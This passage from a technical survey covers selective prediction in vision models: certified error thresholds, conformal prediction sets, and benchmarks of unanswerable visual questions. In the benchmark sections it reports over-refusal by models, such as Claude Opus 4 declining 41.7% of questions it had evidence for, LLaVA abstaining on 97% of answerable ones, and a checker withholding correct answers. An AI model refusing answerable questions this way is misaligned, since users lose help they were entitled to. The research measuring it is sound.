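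The 5% is the limit on the long-run share of wrong labels among the images that the system accepts. The 95% means that at most one calibration set in twenty should, by chance, lead to a threshold whose true risk is above 5%. Neither figure is the probability that a particular label is right. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score leads to low coverage.

The bound applies to a single threshold chosen in advance, but step 4 picks the best of many. Suppose 20 thresholds have a true risk just above 5%, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If those chances were independent, at least one threshold would pass with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The thresholds are tested on the same images, so their results are correlated and the real probability is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, which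 gives each of the 20 a δ of 0.0025. Certifying a 5% risk then takes 117 images without an error instead of 59, and the bound for ten errors in 500 rises to about 4.5%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the correction small by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds, so that a search with 5,000 calibration images tries only 13 thresholds. They applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.5% accuracy, using the maximum softmax probability as the score and a δ of 0.001. With a 1% error target, the classifier labelled 78.6% of the held-out images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it labelled 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

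The paper's certified bounds look too tight. For the 1% target, it reports a bound of 0.99% from about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images, but its formula gives about 1.5% for those counts. The counts therefore do not support a 1% guarantee at the stated confidence level, though the error rates measured on held-out images remain valid. The main ImageNet result guarantees 2% error at almost 60% coverage, counting a prediction as correct if any of five guesses is right. It comes from the same procedure and may have the same problem.

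A system can also meet a risk target by answering almost nothing. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore certifies a maximum risk and a minimum coverage together, along with a utility measure that credits answers and penalizes abstentions. The method needs at least 32 ln(32*m*/δ)/π calibration images, where *m* is the number of candidate settings and π is the minimum coverage. With 35 settings and a δ of 0.05, it needs about 3,200 images for a minimum coverage of 10% and about 32,000 for 1%.

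### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction deals with an uncertain image by giving more labels instead of none. The common version, split conformal prediction, also starts from a calibration set. For each calibration image, it computes how badly the true label fits, for example as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label. It sorts the *n* results and takes *q*, the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, it outputs every label that fits at least that well:

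$$C(x)=\{k:\;1-p_k(x)\le q\}$$

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, *q* is the 90th smallest value. If *q* is 0.8, the set contains every category with a probability of at least 0.2. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.70 for robin, 0.25 for wren and 0.05 for sparrow, the set is {robin, wren}.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the value for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which guarantees that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%. Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", but "containment" is less easily confused with the share of inputs answered.

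A system that outputs a set of labels always outputs something, so it never abstains. Making it abstain whenever the set has more than one label does not guarantee that 90% of the remaining single labels are correct, even if 90% of all sets contain the true label. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get one label, 400 get several, and 100 sets miss the true label. If all 100 misses are among the single labels, 17% of those labels are wrong.

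*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its system abstains on low-confidence images and gives a set of labels for each of the others. The designer sets a minimum coverage and a maximum for a risk such as the share of accepted images whose label set omits the true label.

Selecting images first can break the guarantee, because a threshold computed from the calibration images alone treats the new image differently from the rest. One version of the method therefore recomputes the acceptance threshold for every new image, using its score and all the calibration scores. The new image then goes through the same selection as the others, and the guarantee is exact. A second version sets both thresholds only once, which takes far less computation, and adds a safety margin.

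On CIFAR-10, with a minimum coverage of 70% and a maximum risk of 10%, the version that needs less computation had a risk of about 9.6% and gave an average of 2.45 labels per accepted image. On retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease, it gave an average of 2.57 labels, about half of the possible grades. Accepted images got much smaller label sets than rejected images would have. Geifman and El-Yaniv's system gave a single label to more of the CIFAR-10 images, with far fewer errors. The two studies used different classifiers, so these results are not a fair comparison of the methods, but a valid guarantee clearly does not ensure useful sets. Xu, Guo and Wei also describe a search for thresholds that give smaller sets, but their exact guarantee does not cover the thresholds it finds. Neither version has a guarantee for rejected images.

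### Withholding part of an output

A system can also withhold only the doubtful part of an output. For example, it can delete the least certain of ten claims in a description of a photograph. The system scores each claim separately and asserts only those whose scores reach the threshold. The selective risk is then the share of asserted claims that the picture does not support, which is often called the hallucination rate.

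Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, measured how many claims such a system must give up. Their score compares the model's reading of a claim with and without the picture:

$$s(x,c)=\ell(x,c)-\ell(\varnothing,c)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of claim *c*, and ∅ is a black image. Replacing the picture with the black image should make a claim less probable if it was based on the picture, but hardly change the probability of an invented claim. The main tests used LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and claims that a photograph contained a certain object.

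To hold hallucination at 5%, the system had to withhold 82% of 1,440 claims. Half of the 1,440 were false, so even a score that perfectly separated true claims from false ones would have required withholding nearly half. The 82% figure comes from picking the best threshold in hindsight. In a separate test with 3,000 claims and a certified threshold, the system had to withhold 86%.

Xu, Wu and colleagues argue that a system should examine an image more closely before abstaining. For a borderline claim, their system scores five enlarged crops of the image and keeps the highest score, since a small object may be easier to recognize in a crop. But this step can also raise the scores of false claims and never lowers them, so a threshold calibrated on the original scores becomes too lenient. Running the calibration claims through the same steps and setting the threshold on the new scores corrects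 this. The table shows the share of claims that each method asserted.

| Method | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain only, certified | 14% | 23% | 28% |
| Look again at borderline claims, certified | 6% | 32% | 42% |
| Look again, old threshold | 47% | 60% | 80% |

With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data, while with the certified methods it never did. Looking again at borderline claims helped at the 10% and 20% targets but not at 5%. Looking again involves choosing among seven definitions of "borderline" as well as 17 thresholds, which requires a stricter correction. With an equally strict correction, abstaining alone would have left only 4% of claims asserted at the 5% target.

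The pattern was similar for claims that the model wrote itself. LLaVA-1.5 described 1,563 pictures, and in a sample of one claim per picture, 20.6% were false. With a certified 10% error target, looking again let the system assert 34% of the claims, compared with 24% for abstaining alone. With a 5% target, the system could not assert any claims with either method.

The black-image comparison also works poorly for some kinds of claim, such as those about left and right. Removing the picture affects "the cup is left of the plate" about as much as "the cup is right of the plate", and the score separated true from false left-right claims with an AUROC of only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the picture with its mirror image, in which the true claim becomes false, raised the AUROC to 0.77. Turning pictures upside down to check claims about "above" and "below" gave 0.50. Xu, Wu and colleagues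 attribute this failure to upside-down scenes being strange, which makes the model's probabilities uninformative.

#### Pixels in a segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel, and a system could leave doubtful pixels unlabelled. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so 100 photographs provide only 100 independent observations, however many pixels they contain. An error guarantee for such a system should therefore use one number per image, such as the share of its labelled pixels that are wrong.

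Yu and Liu certify segmentation with one loss per image, and their system accepts or withholds whole images, not individual pixels. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, they used pixel accuracy, and their method certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a standard method did. On ADE20K, where they counted each image as a success or a failure, the standard method's coverage was about 4 points higher. Their bound is tighter when the loss varies little among the accepted images, which is less likely with a pass-or-fail loss.

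#### Error intervals on restored images

Image restoration produces a clear picture from a poor one, such as a sharp MRI scan from a fast, incomplete measurement. Each pixel has a brightness instead of a category, so the system can report a range of values for it. Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, train a network to output a predicted value *f* for each pixel, along with rough guesses *l* and *u* of how far the true value may lie below or above it. They then stretch or shrink all the intervals by a common factor λ:

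$$[\,f-\lambda l,\; f+\lambda u\,]$$

If a pixel has a predicted value of 0.60, *l* is 0.05, *u* is 0.10 and λ is 1.5, the interval runs from 0.525 to 0.75.

Calibration chooses the smallest λ that passes a test. For each of *n* calibration images, one computes the share of true pixel values that fall outside their intervals. The average of these shares, plus a safety margin, must not exceed α:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\alpha$$

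With α and δ both at 0.1 and 1,000 images, the margin is 0.034, so the observed share can be at most 6.6%. With 100 images, the margin is 0.107, and even intervals that never miss would fail the test. Angelopoulos and colleagues used tighter bounds in their experiments, which covered MRI and two kinds of microscopy. They compared four ways to produce the rough guesses. Quantile regression, in which the network estimates a low and a high percentile for each pixel, consistently worked best and gave smaller intervals than the other three. In one knee scan, the restored image showed a detail that did not exist, and the intervals there were wide.

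The guarantee is an average over pixels and images, so the misses can concentrate in the hardest tenth of every picture, which in a medical scan could include the abnormality. The guarantee would not apply to a display that hid pixels with wide intervals, because the error rate among the visible pixels could be higher than the average. Separate intervals also do not describe how errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated. *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems* (2023) later took this correlation into account.

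### Where to spend labelled data

A hospital that wants a certified threshold needs labelled questions of its own. It can use all of them to set the threshold, or use some to improve the score first. A better score can raise coverage, but improving it leaves fewer labels for certification, which loosens the bound.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared two ways of using local labels with five open vision-language models. The scores came from probes, small networks that estimate from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. The first option kept a probe trained on questions about everyday photographs and used all the local labels to set the threshold. The second trained a new probe on half of the labels and used the other half to set the threshold. The researchers set the thresholds with *Learn then Test*, a general framework that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis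 to test.

The table shows the share of answers the system could accept at a certified 20% error rate and 95% confidence. The questions come from SLAKE and are about CT, MRI and X-ray images. All rows use the same type of probe.

| Model | Labelled questions | All labels for the threshold | Half for the probe, half for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 500 | 48.7% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,000 | 54.1% | 64.9% |
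| InternVL3.5-14B | 1,000 | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

With few labels and a score that already worked well, it was better to use all the labels to set the threshold. With about 1,000 labels, a new probe usually gave higher coverage. When the study computed a single guarantee covering all five models, the new probe raised coverage from 6.8% to 37.6% with 1,000 labels. On PATH-VQA, a dataset of questions about pathology slides, setting the threshold alone gave no certified coverage with any number of labels tested, while a new probe reached 11.4% with 2,500 labels. At a stricter error target of 10%, only guarantees for single models certified any coverage, except in one run that divided the labels unevenly. No setting certified any coverage at 5%.

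The certificates also depend on which observations count as independent. All five models answered the same questions, so their answers tend to be right or wrong together. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated every answer as independent, the original probe appeared to certify 26.9% of SLAKE answers, but the resulting threshold exceeded the 20% limit on test data. Treating each question as one observation reduced the certified share to 6.0%. SLAKE also has roughly 12 questions per image. Counting images instead of questions lowered the original probe's coverage at 1,000 labels from 6.8% to zero, while the new probe still reached 30.6%.

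A new probe may partly learn which questions are easy. A classifier that saw only the question text ranked answers better than the original probe on all three datasets, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.695 on SLAKE. The new probe reached 0.835 and certified nearly three times as many SLAKE answers as the text classifier, so it had learned more than which questions are easy. But when Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced each picture with an unrelated one, some answers stayed the same, and on a third dataset no trained probe was less confident in those answers. A language model labeled which answers were correct, and no clinician checked the labels, so the certified error rates are relative to them.

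### Exchangeability and distribution shift

These guarantees all assume that the calibration data and the future data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined data is equally probable. Independent samples from one unchanging source meet this condition, but scans from last year and scans taken this year on a new machine probably do not.

A guarantee can fail when the mix of images changes, even if every kind of image is familiar. Suppose a system's accepted labels are wrong 2% of the time at clinic A and 12% of the time at clinic B. If 80% of the accepted calibration images come from A, the overall risk is 4%. If 70% of the accepted images later come from B, the risk is 9%, although neither the classifier nor the images at either clinic have changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same effect for prediction sets, whose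 containment falls below its target when the mix is harder and rises above it when the mix is easier. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that medical image classifiers met their containment target on familiar data but missed it on images from a different setting. A change in how common each diagnosis is can also break the guarantee.

A guarantee can also hold on average while the method fails on every image of one kind. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that if 10% of images are of a kind that the classifier never saw in training, a method can reach 90% containment by succeeding on all the familiar images and failing on all the others. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average containment does not imply the same containment in each subgroup. A hospital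 that needs a guarantee for each patient group has to calibrate for each group, with enough labeled images from each.

Good validation results do not protect against distribution shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study with tabular data from the COVID-19 period, used a 90% containment target. Containment ranged from 84% to 99.9% in validation, but from 12% to 100% on later data. Statistical tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish harmless shifts from disastrous ones.

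Some methods try to correct for a shift without new labels. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data, which helps if the inputs have changed but the relationship between inputs and labels has not. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data to estimate how much a shift could lower containment and to reduce that loss. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on new images using the classifier's own predictions in place of true labels, with some randomization where the classifier is unsure. On three datasets of small images, this recovered part of the lost containment but made the prediction sets larger. If a site can get new labels, it is simpler to label a fresh sample and certify the threshold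 again, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues recommend after a change of scanner or patient mix.

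## Questions a picture cannot answer

Some questions about a picture cannot be answered because the picture does not contain the information. The VizWiz dataset (Gurari and colleagues, 2018) includes such questions from everyday life, asked by blind people about photographs they took. *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the dataset's unanswerable questions to the poor quality of the photographs. For example, a blind person might ask for the date on a milk carton when the photograph is blurred or shows the wrong side. They have no way to tell that an invented date is wrong, but a reply that the date cannot be read lets them know to take another photograph.

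Most later benchmarks contain questions that researchers made unanswerable on purpose. This lets researchers control what information is missing and compare different kinds of missing information, but the results depend on how they made the questions.

### Kinds of unanswerable question

He et al. asked annotators to write yes-or-no questions about photographs of crowded scenes, and gave them five reasons a photograph might not be enough to answer a question.

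| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Something blocks the view | Do all five people cutting a ribbon wear black shoes? Only two pairs of shoes are visible. |
| A detail is too small or unclear | Are any of the books in a cabinet novels? The titles are illegible. |
| The information is outside the frame | Does a building have fewer than five floors? The photograph cuts it off at the third. |
| Size or position is indeterminate | Is a television screen larger than 15 inches? Nothing nearby gives the scale. |
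| The picture gives no indication | Does the ribbon-cutting mark the opening of a new school? |

A second photograph could resolve the first four, but the last may need information that no picture contains. Other benchmarks add questions about absent objects, ambiguous questions, multiple-choice questions with no correct option, and cases where a picture contradicts its accompanying text.

Whether a question is answerable also depends on who asks it and who answers it. A guest at the ceremony would know what it was for. For this reason, He and colleagues call a question unanswerable if an average person could not answer it from the picture alone. A vision-language model may know much more about a famous building than an average person could tell from the picture.

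### Questions made unanswerable on purpose

The easiest way to make an unanswerable question is to pair a question with a random picture from the same dataset. A study by He and colleagues found that models easily detect these mismatches, since the question usually has nothing to do with the picture. Miyai and colleagues used random pairing in MM-UPD, a 2024 benchmark that also includes multiple-choice questions without the correct option. *UNK-VQA* (2023) instead altered existing questions and pictures in five ways to produce about 10,000 items. It tested Otter, OpenFlamingo, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, and found weaknesses that ordinary visual question answering tests had not revealed.

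The unanswerable questions in TUBench are closely related to their pictures. Besides photographs, the benchmark uses geometry diagrams, tables and screenshots of code, such as a program whose first line is cut off. He and colleagues tested 28 models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best at deciding whether a question had an answer, with an average accuracy of 69.2%. But when they read its explanations, they found that its answer and explanation were both correct in only 41% of cases. Some of its correct answers were therefore lucky or based on something that was not in the picture.

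*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 12,158 questions that needed outside context, rested on a false premise, called for a subjective judgement or were too vague. On average, the models declined 21.3% of them. Size explained little of the difference between models. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined 55.3%, while QVQ-72B-Preview, which is not much smaller, declined 7.4%. About a third of the questions are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a picture of elephants conveys that all living things are connected. Many users would welcome an opinion on such questions, so a low refusal rate on them is not clearly a fault.

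*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 pictures of impossible or fictional things. One question asks what a mechanical horse consumes to keep running. Each question came with four wrong options, and the prompt told the model to reply "5" if it thought the answer was uncertain. The test was then repeated without the options. The table shows how often each model abstained on pictures of fictional and mythological figures.

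| Model | With four wrong options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 79% |
| LLaVA 7B | 0% | 95% |

A list of options evidently makes models much more likely to pick one. LLaVA's 95% is weak evidence that it recognizes unanswerable questions, because without options it also abstained on 97% of 1,000 answerable questions about ordinary photographs. Some of the questions treated as unanswerable are debatable. One asks how Zeus generates electricity, which a person could reasonably answer from Greek myth.

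People also ask unanswerable questions by mistake, for example by writing the wrong year. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, 2026) imitated this by replacing a detail in a question with another of the same type from the same document, such as 2009 with 2011. Of the 2,176 altered questions, 593 were unanswerable. The models saw each document a few pages at a time and had to reply "No answer" every time.

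Those errors add up over a long document. If a model had a 90% chance of being right on each page, independently of the others, it would get every page of a ten-page document right only 35% of the time. On one of the two document collections, OpenAI's o3 was right on 66% of pages but got every page right for only 24% of questions. The best of the 12 models did so for 60%. Napolitano and colleagues found that models did fairly well when a question contained a wrong place name but badly when it referred wrongly to the document's structure. Telling the models that a question might have no answer helped.

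### MM-AQA

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built a benchmark called MM-AQA from two existing tests. Of its 2,079 items, 553 come from MMMU, a set of university-level questions with figures, and 1,526 from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents. About 45% of the items are unanswerable.

The researchers made these items in several steps:

1. For each MMMU question, a language model judged how much the answer depended on the picture.
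2. If the picture was essential, a program altered it, for example by covering at least 70% of it with black rectangles or dividing its brightness by 15. Otherwise, a language model rewrote the question, for example to refer to an object that is not there or to allow two methods with different results.
3. For documents, the alterations included hiding pages, erasing or changing numbers, adding a note that contradicts the contents, and asking about a year that the document does not cover.
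4. Two vision-language models judged whether each altered item still had an answer. If both said it had none, the item went into the benchmark. If both could answer it, the program tried another alteration, up to five times. People decided the cases where the models disagreed.

There are 22 kinds of alteration in total. Human annotators checked a sample of the accepted items and confirmed that 98% were unanswerable.

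Madhusudhan and colleagues score answerable and unanswerable items separately. Answerable accuracy is the share of answerable items the model answers correctly, and unanswerable accuracy is another name for abstention recall. A model that always abstains has 0% answerable accuracy and 100% unanswerable accuracy, so neither score means much alone.

The table shows three settings for each model. The standard prompt does not mention abstaining. The strong instruction tells the model that the user could go to prison for its mistakes and that it should say "I Don't Know" if unsure. The third setting uses the standard prompt, but a second copy of the model reviews each answer and either approves it or replaces it with "I Don't Know".

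| Model and setting | MMMU, answerable | MMMU, unanswerable | Documents, answerable | Documents, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 60.7% | 1.2% | 67.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong instruction | 59.7% | 41.7% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checker | 38.2% | 82.9% | 46.2% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5, standard | 68.3% | 4.9% | 62.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5, strong instruction | 61.8% | 37.2% | 61.2% | 53.5% |
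| GPT-5, checker | 53.6% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, standard | 50.0% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, strong instruction | 47.3% | 18.2% | 59.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, checker | 36.0% | 56.2% | 45.0% | 64.4% |

With the standard prompt, the models almost never abstained on the MMMU items. Asking them to reason step by step made little difference. Claude's abstention rate, for example, rose only from 1.2% to 1.6%. The strong instruction made the models abstain much more often, with a modest drop in accuracy on answerable questions. GPT-5's accuracy dropped the most, by 6.5 points on the MMMU items.

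A threat may not be the most effective prompt. With a prompt to assess what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, Claude scored 64.3% on answerable MMMU questions and 62.8% on unanswerable ones, both higher than with the strong instruction. On documents, the same prompt raised Claude's accuracy on unanswerable questions to 82.8% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones to 46.4%.

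The checker caught more unanswerable items but also withheld many correct answers. Its prompt instructed it to look for flaws and to treat approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining. With the checker, Claude abstained on about half of the answerable MMMU items. Only 58% of its abstentions were on unanswerable items, compared with 88% with the strong instruction.

Answerable accuracy understates the checker's value because it gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer. Of every 100 answerable MMMU items, Claude alone got about 61 right and 39 wrong. With the checker, it got 38 right and 12 wrong and withheld 50. The checker therefore removed 27 wrong answers but also 23 right ones. Under Chow's rule, this tradeoff is worthwhile if the penalty for an abstention is less than about half the penalty for an error, even before counting the unanswerable items.

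Letting the checker send answers back for revision, for up to three rounds, did not improve results overall. GPT-5's accuracy on answerable MMMU questions recovered to 59.1%, but its accuracy on unanswerable ones fell to 45.8%. No model exceeded 65% on both measures in any setting. Madhusudhan and colleagues estimate that a human expert would do far better, but they extrapolated this from scores on other tests, and no person took MM-AQA. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

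### Which defects lead a model to abstain

Madhusudhan and colleagues also broke down the results by type of alteration, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the strong instruction and step-by-step reasoning.

| Source | Alteration | Items | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Question rewritten to ask for something the picture cannot show | 65 | 78.5% |
| MMMU | Question rewritten to be ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
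| MMMU | Picture darkened, blurred or crossed with bars | 60 | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Parts of the picture masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence hidden, masked or blurred | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | Question or table altered so that the document no longer settles it | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

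Their explanation is that models abstain when the gap is obvious from the structure of the input, as with a missing page, and otherwise try to recover an answer from what remains. This fits the documents well but the masked pictures less well, because twenty black rectangles are also an obvious gap. Claude may have answered the masked items without needing the picture. The MMMU questions kept their original wording and answer options, so a model could use general knowledge to pick a plausible one. MMMU is also public, so a model might remember the original answer.

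The low figure for contradictory notes can also be read another way. The alteration left the correct evidence in the document and added a conflicting statement at the end. A careful person might well trust the document's own table over an unexplained note. Abstaining is reasonable, but so is answering from the table and pointing out the conflict, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

Models differ in which source they favour when text and picture disagree, so a conflict that misleads one model may do little harm to another. Basavaraj (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, tested four open models on 2,000 items. With undamaged pictures and accurate text, they answered 92.5% to 94.2% correctly. When the text was false, they abandoned 34.8% to 71.4% of those correct answers. The two LLaVA models relied too heavily on the text, while InternVL3 favoured the picture.

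### Missing evidence from a search

Some questions about a picture need facts that the picture does not show, such as the year a building in a photograph was completed. Many systems search for documents or other pictures to supply those facts, but the search may return nothing useful. In *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied how 20 models respond. They call a reply such as "Sorry, I cannot answer" a "deflection".

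The benchmark has 2,775 questions, each with documents or pictures that support the correct answer and others that look relevant but do not support it. Each model answered with no retrieved evidence, with only the supporting evidence, with a mixture of supporting and misleading evidence, and with only the misleading evidence. Models were instructed to rely only on what they received. The table shows five of the models.

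| Model | Correct, supporting evidence | Deflected, supporting evidence | Deflected, misleading evidence | Wrong, misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 61.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 76.1% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 88.3% | 11.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.6% | 47.1% | 83.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 13.7% | 83.9% |

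Claude Opus 4 declined most often when the evidence was misleading, but it also declined 41.7% of questions when it had the evidence it needed. Subtracting the second column of percentages from the third gives a rough measure of how well a model tells the two situations apart. The difference is 47 points for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three models distinguish good evidence from misleading evidence about equally well, and differ mainly in how readily they decline. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is much worse at making this distinction, with a difference of only 9 points.

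A mix of supporting and misleading evidence is probably closest to ordinary use. Adding misleading items to the supporting ones lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 73.1% to 59.5%. The model answered from the wrong source instead of declining, so its rate of wrong answers doubled to 25.5% while its rate of deflection hardly changed.

Without retrieved evidence, GPT-5 answered 23.7% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 27.0%. Moratelli and colleagues think this is because the questions were in the training data. They had removed every question that any of four open models could answer without retrieval, but larger models memorize more. Newer models may be able to answer questions that require a search today, so the researchers designed their benchmark to let others repeat the filtering with those models.

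### Problems with the benchmarks

Several of these benchmarks used models to choose the items, which affects the scores. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models tried to answer it, so MoHoBench's average of 21.3% is lower than it would be on an unfiltered set. Moratelli and colleagues kept only questions that all four of their screening models answered wrongly without evidence, so a question was dropped if any of the four declined it. This partly explains why those four models had very low deflection rates without evidence, from 1.4% to 7.1%.

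The screening for MM-AQA works in the opposite direction, because it favours defects that models can detect. An item could enter without human review only if two vision-language models both labelled it unanswerable, and those two came from the same families as the models under test. Models from these families could thus identify many of the defects when asked directly, yet they abstained on very few of the MMMU items with the standard prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar gap in language models, whose reasoning often contained expressions of doubt before a definite answer.

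Altered items may also carry traces that natural ones lack. If a photograph has been altered by adding twenty black rectangles, a model could learn to abstain when it sees rectangles without learning to check for evidence. Wording can also reveal that an item was altered. In one MM-AQA example, a problem about a sliding ladder is rewritten to involve an extendable ladder and an equipment log, which makes it more than twice as long as the original, although the stated limit is 120%. Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can identify this type of item from the text alone. Among the MMMU items, Claude also did best on this type.

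*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes such clues in wording as a common weakness of these benchmarks. For its own benchmark, it audited 4,066 candidate unanswerable questions and kept 926. Training a classifier on the questions without the pictures can test for the problem. If the classifier can tell which questions are unanswerable, a high score on the benchmark does not prove that a model examined the picture. Pairing each picture with both an answerable and an unanswerable question, as TUBench does for its photographs, at least prevents a model from succeeding by spotting damaged pictures.

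MoHoBench contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate. LLaVA's results on VisionTrap show that this can happen.

Abstentions can also be miscounted, because MM-AQA identifies them by searching each response for phrases from a list. "I don't know why the author chose this method, but the answer is 12" could count as an abstention, while "the labels on this axis are covered" might not. The strong instruction, unlike the standard prompt, supplies the phrase "I Don't Know", so part of the difference in their abstention rates could come from wording that is more likely to match the list. But Madhusudhan and colleagues used a wide list, so this is unlikely to explain most of a rise from 1.2% to 41.7%.

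Other studies use a language model as the judge. *VisRAG2.0* (2025), for instance, used GPT-5 to decide whether a reply declined for lack of evidence. Such judges agreed with people on 91% of a sample of MoHoBench responses and on over 92% in the deflection study. VisionTrap's fixed reply of "5" is easier to count, but it requires telling the model that it may abstain, which can change how often it does.

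## Estimating how sure a vision-language model is

An image classifier gives a probability for every category on its list, but a vision-language model writes an open-ended answer one token at a time and doesn't directly provide a confidence score for the whole answer. Developers can estimate that confidence by combining the token probabilities, asking the model how sure it is, comparing several of its answers to the same question, or training a second network to predict its errors.

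### Answer-token probability

At each step, the model gives a probability to every token it could write next. These probabilities depend on the picture *I*, the question *q* and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer *s* with *L* tokens is their product:

$$P(s\mid q,I)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(s_l\mid s_{<l},q,I)$$

Every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities, so a long answer scores below a short one even when the model is equally sure of each token. The usual correction is to take the *L*-th root of the product, where *L* is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

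The average can hide one low-probability word among several high-probability ones. Suppose a model answers "The man is looking up", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first four words and 0.40 for "up". The geometric mean is 0.83, although the only word that answers the question has a probability of 0.40. Some systems use only the first token, which works for "yes" or "red" but not for an answer that begins with "The". For multiple-choice questions, a system can compare the probabilities of the option letters, which form a short list like a classifier's classes.

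Companies do not always release token probabilities. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, could not use them for o3 or Gemini-3-Pro, for example.

### Stated confidence and self-evaluation

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to give a number for its confidence along with its answer. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) found that vision-language models usually give a high number even when the answer is made up.

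Stated confidence also tends to be coarse. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model gave only a few confidence values, such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 therefore only reduced coverage from 63.7% to 63.0%, but raising it to 0.92 cut coverage to 17.3%. No threshold would have given a coverage of 40%. The ranking was still useful, since the error rate was 23.6% among all valid answers but 9.4% among those above 0.71. Stated confidence is also not always inflated, as 91% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

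In self-evaluation, where the model judges its own answer, one common score compares the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

$$s=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

Having the model check its own answer avoids the problem of length, since the verdict is a single token however long the answer was. But if the model misread the picture when answering, it may misread it the same way when checking.

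### Agreement among sampled answers

A model that is unsure will often give different answers when it answers the same question several times with some randomness. Simply counting distinct answers overstates the disagreement, because the same answer can take many forms. Semantic entropy corrects for this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Have a language model judge, for each pair of answers, whether each one implies the other. Two answers belong together only if the implication holds in both directions. "A poodle" implies "a dog", but "a dog" does not imply "a poodle", so these stay apart.
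3. Estimate the probability *p(c)* of each group *c*, for example as its share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$U=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Suppose a model answers a question about the colour of a car ten times, with six replies of "red", three of "crimson" and one of "orange". Treating each word as its own group gives

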